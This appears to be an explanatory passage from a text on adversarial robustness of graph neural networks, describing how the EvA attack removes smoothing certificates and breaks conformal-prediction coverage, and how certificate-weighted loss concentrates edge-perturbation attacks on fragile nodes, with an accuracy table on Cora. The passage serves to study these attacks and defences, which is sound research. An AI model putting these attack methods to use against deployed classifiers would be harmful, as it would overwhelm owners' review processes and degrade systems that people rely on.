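Akhondzadeh and colleagues used EvA to reduce the number of nodes that a smoothing certificate covers. They attacked an adversarially trained GPRGNN on Cora ML. The smoothing noise deleted each edge with probability 0.4 and rarely added one, and the certificate allowed for up to three edge deletions and no insertions. Drawing a full set of noisy copies of the graph for every candidate attack would have taken too long, so they kept one set and redrew only the edges that a candidate changed.

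With this noise, a node gets a certificate only if one class has at least about 96.8% of the votes. An attack that lowered the correct class from 98% to 95% would therefore remove the certificate, even though the prediction would still be correct by a wide margin. With a 5% budget, EvA lowered the model's certified accuracy below the accuracy of an MLP, while the smoothed model's accuracy stayed the same.

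The attack did not invalidate any certificate. The certificates for the clean graph did not cover changes to 5% of the edges, and any certificate calculated on the altered graph is still correct for that graph. But the owner could no longer prove that the predictions were stable. If a bank sends every uncertified account to a human reviewer, such an attack could overwhelm the reviewers without causing any wrong predictions. Akhondzadeh and colleagues note that testing the model on held-out labelled nodes would not reveal the attack. A sudden drop in the share of certified nodes might reveal it, if the owner tracks that share.

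EvA also attacks conformal prediction, which provides a different kind of guarantee. For each node, conformal prediction returns a set of possible classes that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. By changing edges, EvA made these sets miss the right class more often than promised. The theorem behind the guarantee is still correct, but it does not cover attackers. It assumes that the test nodes are statistically interchangeable with the nodes used to calibrate the method, and the attack made that assumption false.

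The attack by Wang and colleagues uses certificates as a guide to a model's weak points. The attacker first builds a smoothed version of the target GCN and estimates how many edge changes, $K(u)$, its prediction for each node $u$ can withstand. An existing attack then runs as usual, except that each node's loss has the weight

$$w(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{K(u)}}.$$

A node with $K(u)=0$ has a weight of 0.5, and one with $K(u)=3$ has a weight of about 0.05. The attack therefore uses most of its budget on nodes that seem easy to break. To estimate $K(u)$ for a poisoning attack, the attacker has to train a separate model on each noisy copy of the graph.

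The table shows the GCN's percentage accuracy on Cora after changes equal to 20% of the edges. For comparison, the third column uses weights based on each node's number of links.

| Attack | No weights | Weights from number of links | Weights from certificates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent, cross-entropy | 71 | 70 | 66 |
| Projected gradient descent, Carlini–Wagner loss | 74 | 72 | 70 |
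| Poisoning attack of Xu and colleagues | 62 | 61 | 55 |
| Metattack | 68 | 66 | 62 |

The certificates strengthened all four attacks, but part of the gain may come from correcting a poor choice of loss. The tanh margin would make the same correction without certificates.

This attack harmed an ordinary GCN, which had no certificate. The certificates belonged to the smoothed version, which the attacker used only to choose targets. They were also very rough, because Wang and colleagues used 200 noisy copies for evasion and only 20 for poisoning. Even if all 200 votes agree, the attacker can be 90% confident only that the true share of votes for that class is above 98.9%. With the light noise they used, the standard bound requires a share above 99.95% to certify a single change. The model's owner couldn't rely on such estimates as guarantees, but they are enough for an attacker, who only needs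 to know roughly which nodes are fragile.

### A narrower claim

Certificates do not end the contest between attackers and defenders, but they narrow it. A new attack can always cast doubt on whether a heuristic defence works at all, whereas a valid certificate settles that question for the changes it covers. The remaining dispute is over which changes it should cover, and how much accuracy and computing time the owner is willing to give up for it. An attacker can still add three edges when the proof covers two, change a username instead of an edge, or try to prevent certification. Researchers can respond with broader proofs, so the contest may continue for many rounds. But the proof for two edges remains true for that model and graph, even after someone finds an attack that needs three.
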